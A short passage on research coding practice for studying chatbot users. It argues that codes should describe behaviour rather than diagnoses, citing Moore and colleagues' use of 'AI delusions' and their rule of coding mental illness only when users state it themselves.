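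A codebook makes this error when its codes name conditions instead of behaviour, or when it leaves no way to code a user who says "I love you" to a chatbot as healthy. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" instead of "AI psychosis" because a delusion is a symptom and psychosis is closer to a diagnosis. Their code for mental illness applies only when users explicitly say that they have a disorder or believe they do. A coder following the same rule would leave words such as "addicted" out of Mara's entry unless she had used them herself.
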